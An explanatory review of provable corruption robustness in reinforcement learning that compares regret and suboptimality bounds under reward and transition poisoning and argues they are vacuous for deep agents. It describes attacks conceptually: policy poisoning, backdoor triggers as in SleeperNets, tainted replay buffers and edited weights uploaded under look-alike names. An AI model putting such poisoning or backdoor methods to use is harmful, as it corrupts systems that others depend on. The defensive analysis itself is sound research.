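# Why provable corruption robustness seldom protects deep reinforcement learning pipelines

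## What does it mean to prove that a learner withstands corrupted data?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions in its environment earn the most reward. It receives a numerical reward after each action and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots, game players, recommendation systems and chatbots. Because the agent learns from whatever data reach it, anyone who can alter the data can alter what it learns. Theorists have therefore designed algorithms with a mathematical proof that they still learn well when an adversary corrupts part of the data, a property called corruption robustness. Most of these proofs concern learners much simpler than the neural networks that practical agents use.

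### A robot in a corridor

In a simple example, a robot starts in square 1 of a five-square corridor with a charging dock in square 5. The state is the square where the robot stands. The robot has two actions, left and right. The transition is the rule that determines the next state. Here, the robot moves one square in the chosen direction, or stays put if it hits the end wall. On a wet floor, the rule would instead give the probability of each possible next state. Entering the dock earns a reward of 1, and every other step earns 0. An episode is one complete attempt, which ends when the robot docks or after 100 steps.

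A policy, such as "always right", is a rule that picks an action in each state. To compare policies, theorists usually give later rewards less weight by multiplying a reward that arrives k steps from now by γ^k, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. The discounted sum over an episode is the return, and the value of a policy is its average return. With γ = 0.9, the value of "always right" from square 1 is 0.9³ = 0.729, because the policy reaches the dock and earns the reward on the fourth step. From square 4 the value is 1, because the reward comes at once.

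Most real tasks need a γ closer to 1. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, uses the example of γ = 0.99, where a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that needs 15 steps and 0.84 to one that needs 17. With this γ, an agent looks ahead on the order of 1/(1 − γ) = 100 steps.

The suboptimality gap is the value of the best policy minus the value of the learned one. A robot that always goes left never docks, so its value is 0 and its gap is 0.729, the largest possible in this corridor. Regret adds up the gaps over all training episodes, so low regret requires the agent to learn quickly as well as correctly. If the robot goes left for the first 200 of 1,000 episodes and then heads right, its regret is 200 × 0.729, or about 146.

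If someone adds 0.08 to the robot's reward each time it hits the left wall, hitting the wall for a whole episode appears to be worth about 0.08/(1 − 0.9) = 0.8. This is more than the 0.729 from going to the dock, so an agent that optimises the corrupted rewards competently will stay at the wall, a policy that earns nothing in the uncorrupted corridor. The false bonus is less than a tenth the size of the true reward, but it is enough to mislead the agent because the agent can collect it repeatedly.

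### Three ways to store what the agent has learned

Many agents estimate, for each state and action, the return that follows from taking that action there. In the corridor, a table of ten entries holds all these estimates. Tables make proofs easier because each entry depends only on data about its own state and action. If an entry averages n rewards between 0 and 1, and an adversary falsifies m of them, the average moves by at most m/n. But tables become impractical when there are many states. A camera with only 100 black-or-white pixels can produce 2^100 different images, about 10^30, which is far too many to store in a table.

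A linear model replaces the table with a weighted sum of features, which are known quantities that describe a state and action. In the corridor, one feature with a weight of 1 is enough for the best policy. That feature is 0.9 raised to the number of steps that remain after the action. Proofs usually require more than this. The linear value function assumption in *Robust Policy Gradient against Strong Data Corruption* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) requires one set of features to fit the returns of *every* policy, with separate weights for each policy. Under "always left", the only action with a nonzero return is a step right from square 4, and no weight on the single feature gives 1 there and 0 everywhere else. Ten features, one for each pair of square and action, would satisfy the assumption, but the model would then be the same as the table.

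Deep reinforcement learning uses neural networks, which pass each observation through layers of adjustable numbers called weights and learn their own features from the data. One update to the weights shifts the estimates for many states at once, including states absent from the altered data, and no simple bound such as m/n limits the shift. Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write that theoretical understanding of the leading deep algorithms is still limited, and that the robustness results for simpler settings do not apply to them. The difficulty extends beyond reinforcement learning. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, compare machine learning with cryptography and find no information-theoretic security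 proofs for widely used machine learning algorithms.

### The pipeline, and who could tamper with it

Training a deep agent takes a chain of software and data, and different people have access to different links.

1. The simulator receives an action and computes the next state. Its developer, or a cloud company that runs it, could change those dynamics. With common robotics simulators such as MuJoCo and PyBullet, users compute the rewards in their own code, as Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, point out. A malicious developer could then neither read nor edit the rewards, but would still control every transition.
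2. Observations are what reaches the agent of the state, such as camera pixels or laser distances. The author of the code that crops and rescales the images could add a pattern to them.
3. Actions travel back to the environment, and code on the way could swap one for another, which *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists as action poisoning. Where several agents train together, a rival agent can also do harm merely by how it plays. The attacker in *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025) has no more access than any honest participant.
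4. Rewards come from a formula or from people. Where they come from people, a user can supply false ones on purpose.
5. Stored data are the agent's record of recent experience, kept in a buffer, or a fixed dataset in the case of offline reinforcement learning. An intruder on the training machine could edit either. The author of the buffer code could do so without any intrusion: Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, built a tainted buffer that corrupts every model trained with it, even one trained again from scratch.
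6. The policy update is the learning algorithm proper, which turns stored data into new weights. Teams often import it from a public library, so a contributor to the library could change it, down to the random number generator.
7. Saved weights are the finished product, a file that people download and share. Vyas and colleagues describe an attacker who takes a trained model, edits its weights and uploads it under a deceptively similar name. The edit takes minutes on a graphics processor and needs no training data.
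8. Deployment puts the fixed policy to work, where anyone able to place an object in front of the camera can influence what it sees.

Corruption-robustness theorems cover a narrow part of this chain. The adversary of Zhang and colleagues, one of the strongest in the literature, can replace the rewards and next states that the learner receives, but it cannot rewrite the learning code or the saved weights. Such a theorem therefore covers tampering with a simulator's transitions, if the amount is small enough, but not with the weights file.

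Attacks also differ in when they occur. Vassilev and colleagues distinguish poisoning, which interferes with training, from evasion, which interferes with the inputs of a finished model. Poisoning changes the policy, while evasion changes only the policy's inputs. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (2020) gives an example of evasion in a video game, where small changes to the pixels of one frame make a trained player choose a different action. Observation perturbation, which alters the agent's observations of the state, can happen during training too. Reward poisoning works only during training, because a fixed policy no longer learns from its rewards.

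Within training, poisoning an agent as it learns is harder than editing a stored dataset. The attacker must choose each change without knowing what the agent will do next, whereas someone editing the dataset sees all of it before changing anything.

### What the attacker wants

Some attackers simply want the agent to perform badly. Xu and colleagues define their attack's goal as minimizing the value, in the true environment, of the best policy the agent finds during training. A suboptimality gap measures this damage, so a theorem that limits the gap limits the attacker's success.

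An attacker may instead want the learner to adopt one particular policy, good or bad, while changing the rewards as little as possible. *Policy Poisoning in Batch Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2019) calls this *policy poisoning*. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) formulates it as an optimisation problem in which the attacker picks the reward function closest to the true one, among all those that make the target policy the single best by a chosen margin. In the corridor, an attacker who wants the robot at the wall and can change only the reward there needs a bonus just above 0.0729, so the 0.08 in the earlier example was close to the smallest bonus that works.

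The gap is a poorer guide here. Suppose an advertising system can show one of two adverts, which users click 5.0% and 4.9% of the time, and the second advertiser poisons the data until the system always shows the second advert. The attacker's advert is then shown every time, yet the system's click rate is only a tenth of a percentage point below the best it could achieve.

The last goal is a backdoor, meaning behaviour that appears only when a trigger is present in the observation. A corridor robot with a backdoor would drive to its dock as usual, but reverse if somebody stuck a yellow square on the wall. *SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) gives the attacker two objectives. The agent should take the attacker's chosen action whenever it sees the trigger, and the attack success rate is the share of cases in which it does. When the trigger is absent, the agent's return, called its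 clean return, should match that of an honestly trained agent. The attacker usually has to tamper both in training, to plant the behaviour, and in use, to show the trigger. Theorists measure the suboptimality gap in the uncorrupted environment, where no trigger appears, so a small gap is part of this attacker's aim.

### Two ways to count corruption

This line of work goes back to *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018), which was motivated by click fraud and fake reviews. Bandits are a simpler problem than reinforcement learning, with a single state in which the learner repeatedly picks one of several options ("arms"). Lykouris and colleagues noticed that standard bandit algorithms base most of their decisions on a few early observations, so an adversary who corrupts those can make the learner discard the best arm permanently.

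Any proof of robustness needs a limit on the adversary, because nothing can be learned from data that are entirely false. One way to set it is a corruption budget C, which caps the total corruption. The unit varies from paper to paper, which makes results easy to misread. In the bandit paper, C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward. *Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning* (Lykouris, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to problems with many states. It counts corrupted episodes and lets the adversary change the rewards and transitions inside them arbitrarily. Xu and colleagues count corrupted steps and separately limit the change at each step.

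The other way is to set a contamination fraction ε, the share of episodes that the adversary may alter. Zhang and colleagues use this fraction, which they took from robust statistics.

An attack that looks tiny in one unit can exhaust the corruption budget in another. Suppose a training run has 10,000 episodes of 100 steps each, and an adversary adds 0.5 to a single reward in each of 1,000 episodes. Measured by size, C is 500. Measured in steps, C is 1,000 out of a million, or 0.1% of the data. Measured in episodes, C is again 1,000, but ε is 10%. If the adversary instead changes one reward in every episode, it still corrupts only 1% of the steps, but ε reaches 100% and theorems stated in episodes no longer guarantee anything.

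A budget and a fraction also behave differently as training gets longer. With C fixed at 1,000 episodes, the corrupted share falls from 10% in a run of 10,000 episodes to 0.1% in a run of a million. With ε fixed at 10%, the million-episode run contains 100,000 corrupted episodes. The fraction better describes a public service where a steady share of users is malicious, while the budget suits a break-in that somebody discovers and stops.

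### The form of a robustness theorem

A robustness theorem has three parts. The first is a set of assumptions about the environment and the learner, such as that the number of states is finite or the value function is linear, that rewards stay within a known range on average, and that all clean episodes come from one unchanging environment. The second specifies how much tampering is allowed, what the adversary knows, and when it acts. In the 2019 model of Lykouris and colleagues, the adversary must decide whether to corrupt an episode before it starts. Zhang and colleagues let the adversary watch every step and tamper after seeing the action and its outcome, which is much harder to withstand.

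The last part is a bound on the loss, in one of two shapes:

- with probability at least 1 − δ, the regret over K episodes is at most f(K, C, size of the problem);
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the suboptimality gap of the final policy is at most g(ε, size of the problem), given enough data.

The small number δ allows for bad luck in sampling. The size of the problem means the number of states and actions, or of features, together with the length of an episode or 1/(1 − γ). The strength of the guarantee depends on how fast f and g grow. A good f grows more slowly than K when C is fixed, so the average gap per episode shrinks during training. A good g is close to zero when ε is. Zhang and colleagues also prove that corrupting a constant fraction of episodes leaves some loss that no amount of further data removes, so g generally cannot be zero when ε is above zero.

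Such a bound is useful only if it is smaller than the largest possible regret. In 10,000 corridor episodes, the regret cannot exceed 10,000 × 0.729 = 7,290, whatever the robot does. A theorem that bounds it by 729 therefore guarantees that the average gap is at most a tenth of the worst possible gap. A bound of 8,000 would also be true, but theorists would call it vacuous because it rules nothing out.

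A proof covers every adversary within the stated limits, including those nobody has thought of yet, whereas an experiment covers only the attacks somebody tried. Xu and colleagues warn that tests against weak attacks can give "a false sense of security". But a proof's conclusion holds only when its premises do. If the features do not fit, or the adversary alters one episode more than the budget allows, the theorem is still correct but no longer applies to the agent.

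## What do the theorems promise, and to which learners?

Since 2019, theorists have steadily proved better bounds against stronger adversaries, but almost every theorem still concerns an agent that keeps a table or a linear model with known features. Particular steps in the proofs rely on this restriction. Below, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the length of an episode, and d is the number of features. "Of order √T" means at most a constant times √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

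### Many learners with different tolerance

In 2019, Lykouris and colleagues extended corruption budgets from bandits to episodic reinforcement learning, where neither of the usual exploration methods was adequate. Most reinforcement learning algorithms with guarantees are optimistic: they take the action whose return could be highest given the data so far. This leaves them as vulnerable to early corruption as standard bandit algorithms. The usual remedy in bandits is action elimination, which picks at random among all actions that could still be best. But if an agent must make twenty correct choices in a row to see any reward, choosing randomly between two actions at each step succeeds about once in a million episodes. Lykouris and colleagues prove that the regret of naive elimination grows exponentially with the length of the episode.

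Their algorithm runs about log T copies of a learner. Copy ℓ receives each episode with a probability of about 2^−ℓ. If 1,000 episodes are corrupt, the tenth copy receives about one of them on average, because 2^10 is 1,024, and slightly wider confidence intervals are enough to compensate. This copy learns slowly, so it seldom controls the agent. Instead, each copy gives the next, less tolerant copy a list of actions that could still be best, and that copy must choose from the list. Two copies may steer the agent to different states, which would leave the more tolerant one without data from the states where the other makes mistakes. The algorithm therefore sometimes switches to a more tolerant copy mid-episode. It does not need C as an input.

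Zhang and colleagues summarise the resulting regret as C√T for tables and C²√T for linear models. The version accepted for publication has a further term for tables. Apart from constants and logarithms, the bound is

C·H³·√(SAT) + H⁶·A·(S²C + SC²),

where C counts corrupted episodes and T counts steps. The term in C² overtakes the first one when C exceeds √(T/(SA))/H³, which with episodes of 100 steps happens almost at once. If some actions are clearly worse than others, a second form of the bound replaces √T with a power of log T. The linear theorem assumes a linear MDP, meaning that both the rewards and the transition probabilities are weighted sums of known features. This is stricter than the linear value function assumption.

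C multiplies √T because the copy tolerant enough to correct the others receives only about one episode in C, so their mistakes can last about C times as long. Zhang and colleagues point out that the bounds become vacuous when C reaches √T for tabular models and T^(1/4) for linear models. For a million steps, these limits are 1,000 and 32 episodes. The tolerated share of corrupt data also shrinks as training continues, so any fixed percentage of malicious users, however small, eventually exceeds it.

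### From C times √T to C plus √T

*Improved Corruption Robust Algorithms for Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Du and Jamieson, 2021) removed the multiplication, reaching √T + C² for tabular problems, but its algorithm is too slow for all but small problems. *A Model Selection Approach for Corruption Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Dann and Zimmert, 2021) then reached √T + C, which matches a known lower bound, with an efficient algorithm that does not need to know C. Dividing by T, the number of episodes, gives an average gap of 1/√T + C/T. The first term vanishes with training and the second stays at the corrupted share, so a small constant percentage of corruption now causes a small constant loss.

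The method uses model selection to handle the unknown amount of corruption, C. Several base learners each assume a different amount, and the algorithm picks one at random for each episode. A learner that assumes little corruption has a tighter regret bound. If its reward falls short of a more tolerant learner's by more than that bound allows, its assumption must be wrong, and the algorithm drops it.

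Wei and colleagues measure C by summing the sizes of the changes, and completely changing one transition can add about H to the total. With 100-step episodes, C therefore reaches T when one episode in a hundred contains such a change, and the bound is vacuous. The base learners' bounds also multiply C by S and A, which the short form √T + C omits.

The guarantees are weaker for linear models. Wei and colleagues show that obvious extensions of standard linear algorithms suffer regret of order √(CT) from C corrupted rounds. Their computationally efficient algorithm for linear MDPs has a bound of the same order. They can reduce it to √T + C, but only with a computationally inefficient algorithm. For more general function classes, they prove a bound of √((1+C)T), also with an inefficient algorithm.

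The problem is hard because an adversary can corrupt transitions. If it can change only the rewards, algorithms exist whose regret is almost as low as without an adversary. *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses* (2026) cites a 2026 result that if the adversary can change the transitions in every episode, the best achievable regret over K episodes is of order √((SA)^H·K). This bound raises the number of state-action pairs to the power of the episode length, so even the corridor would need an enormous number of episodes, and some limit on C is unavoidable.

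### A loss that no algorithm can avoid

In all these results, the adversary commits to its corruptions before the episode begins, so the learner can protect itself by choosing at random. The adversary in Zhang and colleagues' work acts after each choice, so randomizing no longer protects the learner. This adversary also knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and it can set the reward to any real number.

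Against this adversary, every algorithm has some environment in which it has at least a 1/4 probability of failing to find a policy with a gap below ε/(2(1 − γ)). The proof uses two environments that the adversary can make look the same. In both, the agent makes one choice that matters, between actions A and B, and then stays permanently in one of two states, which give rewards of 1 and 0 at every step. If ε is 10%, action B leads to the rewarding state half the time in both environments, while action A leads there 45% of the time in the first and 55% in the second. B is therefore the better action in the first environment and A in the second, and the wrong choice lowers the chance of reaching the rewarding state by five percentage points. With γ = 0.99, that state has a value of 100, so the wrong choice produces a gap of 5.

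An adversary in the first environment changes some of A's failures into successes until A appears to succeed 55% of the time, which requires altering at most about 10% of the episodes. The learner then sees the same data as it would in the second environment without tampering, so any conclusion it draws is wrong in one of the two environments. More episodes would not help, because they would look the same too. The learner's probability of error is 1/4 because the number of outcomes the adversary must change is random and stays within the allowance at least half the time, and the learner then guesses wrong half the time.

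This impossibility result is mild, because corrupting 10% of the episodes forces a loss of only 5% of the maximum. The guarantees that theorists can prove against this adversary are much weaker than this limit allows.

### Why natural policy gradient tolerates false rewards of ordinary size

Zhang and colleagues first prove something about an existing algorithm, natural policy gradient, a close relative of the trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) that many deep agents use. In the linear case it repeats three steps:

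1. Run the current policy for M episodes. From each, record one state and action and the total reward that followed.
2. Use linear regression to find weights w with which the weighted features predict those totals.
3. In every state, multiply the probability of each action by e^(η × predicted return), where η is the learning rate, and rescale the probabilities so that they sum to 1.

If the regression predicts 0.2 more for "right" than for "left" and η is 1, the odds of "right" rise by a factor of e^0.2, or 1.22.

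The proof has two parts. The first bounds the average gap by the sum of two terms. One shrinks with the square root of the number of updates, and the other is proportional to the square root of the regression's mean squared error. The second part limits how far an adversary can raise this error. If false rewards must lie between 0 and 1, as true average rewards do, then no recorded total is likely to go far beyond the effective horizon, which is about 1/(1 − γ) times a logarithm. Each corrupted episode can then pull on the regression only so hard, and a share ε of them produces a squared error of order ε. The square root turns this into a gap of order √ε. With all factors, the bound is

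W·√(A·κ·ε/(1 − γ)³),

where W limits the length of the weight vector. The adversary gains nothing in this bound by saving its corrupted episodes for a few updates, because the square root grows ever more slowly and an even spread makes the sum largest.

The algorithm works unmodified and without being given ε. The bound does not depend directly on d, although W can grow with the size of the problem. The theorem does require that the learner can begin episodes from a distribution of states and actions that includes those the best policy visits, and κ measures how well that distribution covers them. If the best policy spends 20% of its time in some state and the learner starts there 2% of the time, κ is at least 10. Engineers can often arrange such starts in a simulator, but not on a road. The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that has to find the useful states by itself. Zhang and colleagues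 prove a gap of order d²·ε^(1/7) for a version that explores, with settings that depend on ε.

### The SEVER filter

The √ε result requires the limit on false rewards. Without it, an adversary could report a total of −1,000,000 for one of 10,000 episodes and lower the average by 100. Filtered Policy Gradient, the main algorithm of Zhang and colleagues, therefore keeps steps 1 and 3 but replaces the ordinary regression in step 2 with one that discards outliers. They take the filter from *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018).

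1. Fit the weights to all the points.
2. For each point, compute the gradient of its squared error. This is the prediction error multiplied by the features, and it gives the direction and force with which the point pulls on the weights.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each, and find the direction in which the results vary most (the top singular vector of the matrix they form).
4. Give each point a score, the square of its component along that direction.
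5. If the average score is below a threshold, stop and return the weights.
6. Otherwise draw a random number between 0 and the highest score, delete every point that scores at least as much, and begin again.

A point's chance of deletion is thus proportional to its score, and the highest-scoring point always goes.

Outliers do harm only if their gradients are large and point the same way, which also inflates the variance in that direction. Suppose that clean gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction, and that 2% of the points have gradients of 30 in one direction. These points shift the average by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6, but they also add about 0.02 × 30² = 18 to the variance there, so the filter finds the direction easily. In general, a share ε of outliers that shifts the average by Δ adds about Δ²/ε to the variance. Outliers that escape the filter by keeping the variance near its clean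 level σ² can therefore shift the average by only about σ√ε.

Simpler filters miss such attacks. Deleting the points that the model predicts worst can fail, for example, because coordinated outliers can pull the model so far towards themselves that it predicts them better than the real data. In a spam detection test with 1% of the training data corrupted, Diakonikolas and colleagues report an error of 7.4% for SEVER and between 13.4% and 20.5% for other filters, compared with 3% without corruption.

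The guarantee requires the clean gradients to have limited variance in every direction, whatever the weights. SEVER then has at least a 9/10 probability of finding an approximate critical point, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the true error by much. The remaining error does not grow with d, although the amount of data needed does. In linear regression every critical point is a global minimum, so finding a critical point is enough. Diakonikolas and colleagues also allow for neural networks, but a network can have critical points far from its best weights, so the theorem does not ensure that its predictions are good.

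In reinforcement learning, even clean data are noisy. Zhang and colleagues bound the variance of a recorded total by γ/(1 − γ)² plus a term for noise in the rewards. With γ = 0.99, the first term is 9,900, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 100. A filter that accepts clean data this variable must also accept fairly large false totals.

With SEVER, the regression's squared error is of order √ε, compared with ε for bounded rewards. The gap again scales with the square root of this error, so for Filtered Policy Gradient it is of order ε^(1/4). The result still requires a linear value function and good starting states. For ε = 1%, the lower bound scales with 0.01, the bounded-reward result with 0.1 and the filtered result with 0.32, before other factors. Nobody knew in 2021 how much of this difference was unavoidable, and Zhang and colleagues list it among their open questions.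 They also built a neural-network version, but the theorem does not apply to it.

### Why a fixed dataset is harder to protect

An agent that learns online can collect more data about an action it is unsure of, but an offline agent has only its dataset. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies the offline case with an adversary who can inspect the data and replace a share ε of the recorded steps. It proves that in a linear MDP no algorithm can guarantee a gap below the order of d·H·ε.

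The factor d arises because the adversary can concentrate its changes on one part of the data. The corridor has ten pairs of square and action, so at least one pair accounts for no more than 10% of the data. An adversary who may alter 1% of all steps can make every change to this pair and falsify at least a tenth of its records. With 10% it can falsify all of them, leaving no information in the dataset about how much reward the action really brings. Robustness becomes impossible when d reaches 1/ε, which for 1% corruption means 100 features. This holds even if the adversary can change only the rewards, or if the learner decides beforehand how to distribute the data. In ordinary supervised learning, by contrast, the error of robust methods does not grow with the dimension.

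When the data cover every direction of the feature space, a variant of least-squares value iteration comes close to this limit. The algorithm works backwards from the last step of the episode and estimates returns by robust regression. Its gap is of order H³·ε/ξ, where ξ measures how well the data cover the least-covered direction. In the tabular case, ξ is the share of the data that falls on the rarest state-action pair. Since ξ cannot exceed 1/d, this gap is at least of order H³·d·ε. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (2023) extends such bounds beyond linear models.

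Few real datasets cover every action well. Recordings of good drivers, for example, rarely show a car steering into a wall. Zhang and colleagues handle this with pessimism, which lowers the estimated return of actions that the data cover thinly. The guarantee weakens to √ε, and the size of the penalty depends on ε, so the engineer has to know how much of the data is corrupt. They also prove that no algorithm can do without this knowledge. Suppose a dataset records two actions. The first makes up 5% of the records and always earned 1, while the second earned 0.5 on average. If the data are clean, the first action is better. If an adversary altered 5% of the data, the first action may actually always earn 0. An algorithm that learns correctly from all clean datasets has to choose the first action, so it loses 0.5 if the data were corrupted in this way. An online agent would try the first action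 more often, until it made up so much of the data that altering 5% could no longer fake its results.

### A defence that assumes a thrifty attacker

Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, in *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning*, put no limit on the amount of corruption. They assume instead that the attacker changes the rewards as little as possible. Where the attacker had to make an alternative action look worse than the target policy, it therefore stops as soon as the alternative falls short by exactly the chosen margin. The defender can find the target policy by solving the poisoned problem, and then look for single-action deviations that are worse by exactly this margin. These deviations show which true rewards could have produced the poisoned ones.

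The defender picks the policy that does best under the least favourable of the possible true rewards. Standard methods solve this optimisation problem efficiently. The theorem guarantees that the policy earns at least as much under the true rewards as under the poisoned ones. In a chain of four states, the best policy has a true score (the discounted return times 1 − γ) of 0.34, and the attacker's target policy has −0.42. The defender's policy scores 0.03, which reduces the loss relative to the best policy from 0.76 to 0.31.

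The defender needs a finite table, the exact transition probabilities and an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the attacker's margin is even slightly larger than the defender assumed, no deviation fits the pattern, so the poisoned rewards become the only candidate and the agent adopts the attacker's policy. Even when the attacker stays within the limit, the defended policy can be worse than the attacker's. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which the defence provably limits the attacker's influence, and shows that without this condition the defended policy can be arbitrarily worse.

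### What the theorems of 2025 and 2026 add

Recent work has mostly tightened the bounds for simple learners or studied those learners in new settings. *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (October 2026) covers linear bandits, where the learner faces a single repeated decision. It addresses a factor of √d between the best earlier bound and the ideal d√T + dC, so theorists were still working out the right power of d five years after Filtered Policy Gradient.

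*Policy Optimization Achieves Data-Dependent Regret Bounds in MDPs with Unknown Transitions* (Li, Tsuchiya and Yamanishi, 2026) studies policy optimisation, the family to which many deep algorithms belong, in a tabular form that keeps a separate distribution over actions for each state. With corruption C, the regret is of order U + √(UC), where U grows only with log²T but contains the factor H⁴S²A and is large when the best action is only slightly better than the next. The adversary can change the losses but not the transitions. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) also assumes uncorrupted transitions. It studies Q-learning, the classic algorithm that keeps a running estimate of the return of each state and action. At each step, there is a fixed probability that the learner sees a reward chosen by the adversary instead of the true one.

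*On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) studies environments that react to the policy, as when a recommender system changes its users' tastes. States and actions are again finite, and the policy's influence on the environment must be limited. The method repeatedly retrains the policy on data in which a share ε is corrupt. It converges, with an error of order √ε, to a stable policy, meaning one that is optimal for the environment it brings about. The theorem does not bound the suboptimality gap, because another policy might bring about a better environment and earn more reward there.

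Tran, Nika and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Offline Reinforcement Learning with Corruption Robustness*, come closest to the scale of deep learning. They study linear models with more features than recorded episodes, where earlier offline bounds are vacuous, and assume that only s of the d features matter. Their bound grows with s instead of d. For data that cover only the best policy, the gap is of order √(sε) with a regression method that is too slow in general, and larger with an efficient one. The usual form of pessimism, a separate penalty for each state and action, fails in this setting because the relevant features are unknown and the penalties become too large. They instead use an actor-critic method, which estimates the value of a whole policy and then improves it.

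In a linear model, the features stay fixed, however many there are. Corrupted data can shift only their weights, and the regression lemmas in all the linear proofs measure that shift. In a neural network, an attack can also change the features.

The table lists the main results, with only the most important factors in each guarantee.

| Result | Learner | Tampering allowed | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
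| Lykouris and colleagues | table | rewards and transitions in C episodes, fixed before each episode | regret C√T + C² |
| Lykouris and colleagues | linear MDP | the same | regret C²√T |
| Wei and colleagues | table | rewards and transitions, C adds up the size of changes | regret √T + C |
| Wei and colleagues | linear MDP | the same | regret √T + √(CT), or √T + C inefficiently |
| Zhang and colleagues, natural policy gradient | linear value function, good starting states | share ε of episodes, during the episode, false rewards between 0 and 1 | gap √ε |
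| Zhang and colleagues, Filtered Policy Gradient | the same | share ε of episodes, any false reward | gap ε^(1/4) |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline | linear MDP, data cover everything | share ε of recorded steps | gap ε/ξ, at best dε |
| Zhang and colleagues, offline | linear MDP, data cover a good policy, ε known | the same | gap √ε, times a factor that grows with d |
| *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* | table, known transitions | smallest reward change that installs a target policy | true return at least the poisoned return |
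| Li and colleagues | table | losses only, total size C | regret U + √(UC) |
| Pollatos and colleagues | table, environment reacts to policy | share ε of data points | distance √ε from a stable policy |
| Tran and colleagues | linear MDP, s relevant features, data cover the best policy | share ε of recorded episodes | gap √(sε), inefficiently |

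## What is left of the bounds with a neural network and a realistic amount of corruption?

The guarantees in the table show how the loss grows with ε or C but leave out most other factors. Even at ε = 0.01, where √ε is only 0.1, a bound of order √ε can be too large to rule out any possible loss if the factors multiplying √ε are large.

### One corrupted episode in a hundred

Suppose that γ is 0.99 and rewards lie between 0 and 1, so that the greatest possible return is 100, and that an adversary corrupts 1% of the episodes. To flatter the bounds, set every other factor to 1, including the hidden constants. The lower bound of Zhang and colleagues, ε/(2(1 − γ)), is then 0.5, so no algorithm can reliably lose less than that. Their upper bound for natural policy gradient becomes

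√(ε/(1 − γ)³) = √(0.01 × 1,000,000) = 100,

which is the entire return. For Filtered Policy Gradient, the bound is ε^(1/4)/(1 − γ)², or about 0.316 × 10,000 = 3,160. Both bounds are vacuous.

Natural policy gradient is guaranteed to lose at most 10 only if ε is at most 10^−4, or one corrupted episode in 10,000. For Filtered Policy Gradient, the same guarantee requires an ε of at most 10^−12, so a run of a million episodes could not contain any corrupted episodes.

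The bounds are loose mainly because the horizon is long. The largest possible return grows in proportion to 1/(1 − γ), but the first bound grows as this quantity to the power 1.5 and the second as its square. At γ = 0.9 the largest possible return is 10 and the bound for natural policy gradient is 3.2, so the bound does rule out some outcomes. In the corridor γ is also 0.9, but the robot can earn its reward only once, so the largest possible gap is 0.729 and the bound is more than four times that.

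Setting W to 1 is too low for a learner that has to predict returns of 100. The features have a length of at most 1, so a weighted sum of them cannot exceed W, and W must be at least 100. This raises the bound for natural policy gradient to 10,000, and a loss of at most 10 requires an ε of 10^−8. Zhang and colleagues also prove a tabular version without W, but it has (1 − γ)^5 in place of (1 − γ)³ and also gives 10,000. If the starting states match the best policy poorly and κ is 100, all these bounds grow by another factor of ten.

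An adversary who controls 1% of the episodes may still be unable to ruin the agent. An upper bound combines the worst case at every stage of the proof, and perhaps no single attack achieves all of them together. In the example with γ = 0.99, the largest loss that an adversary can force on natural policy gradient could be anywhere between 0.5 and 100, and a particular attack may do less. But an engineer who expects 1% corruption cannot cite the theorem as a reason to trust the agent. Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) also argue, in *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, that such bounds offer qualitative insight but no usable certificate, because they measure the distance from an optimal policy that is unattainable in practice.

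With 1% corruption in a million episodes, the corruption budget C is 10,000. If returns lie between 0 and 1, C√T is then 10 times the largest possible regret and C²√T is 100,000 times as large, since these bounds become vacuous once C reaches 1,000 and 32, respectively. The factors these expressions omit matter even more. For the corridor with 100-step episodes and a single corrupted episode, the full tabular bound of Lykouris and colleagues exceeds the number of training steps until about 9 × 10^13 steps, which would take almost three years on a simulator running a million steps per second.

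The additive bounds are much better. With the same 1% corruption, √T + C is 11,000, an average loss of 0.011 per episode. Theory can therefore handle more than a vanishing share of corrupt data, but how large a share depends on the omitted factors and on the unit in which corruption is measured.

### Steps, episodes and sizes

Suppose an adversary alters 0.5% of the steps in a run of 10,000 episodes with 1,000 steps each. If it rewrites whole episodes, ε, measured as the fraction of episodes corrupted, is also 0.5%, but if it alters five steps in every episode, ε is 100%. If it picks steps at random, the probability that an episode has no altered steps is 0.995^1000, or 0.7%, so ε is 99.3%. To keep ε at 1%, an adversary that picks steps at random could alter only about one step in 100,000.

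When the tampering happens during data collection, Liu and colleagues count altered episodes, because a false transition changes what the agent does next and so affects the rest of the episode. Editing a stored dataset changes only the edited steps, so in that case they count altered steps.

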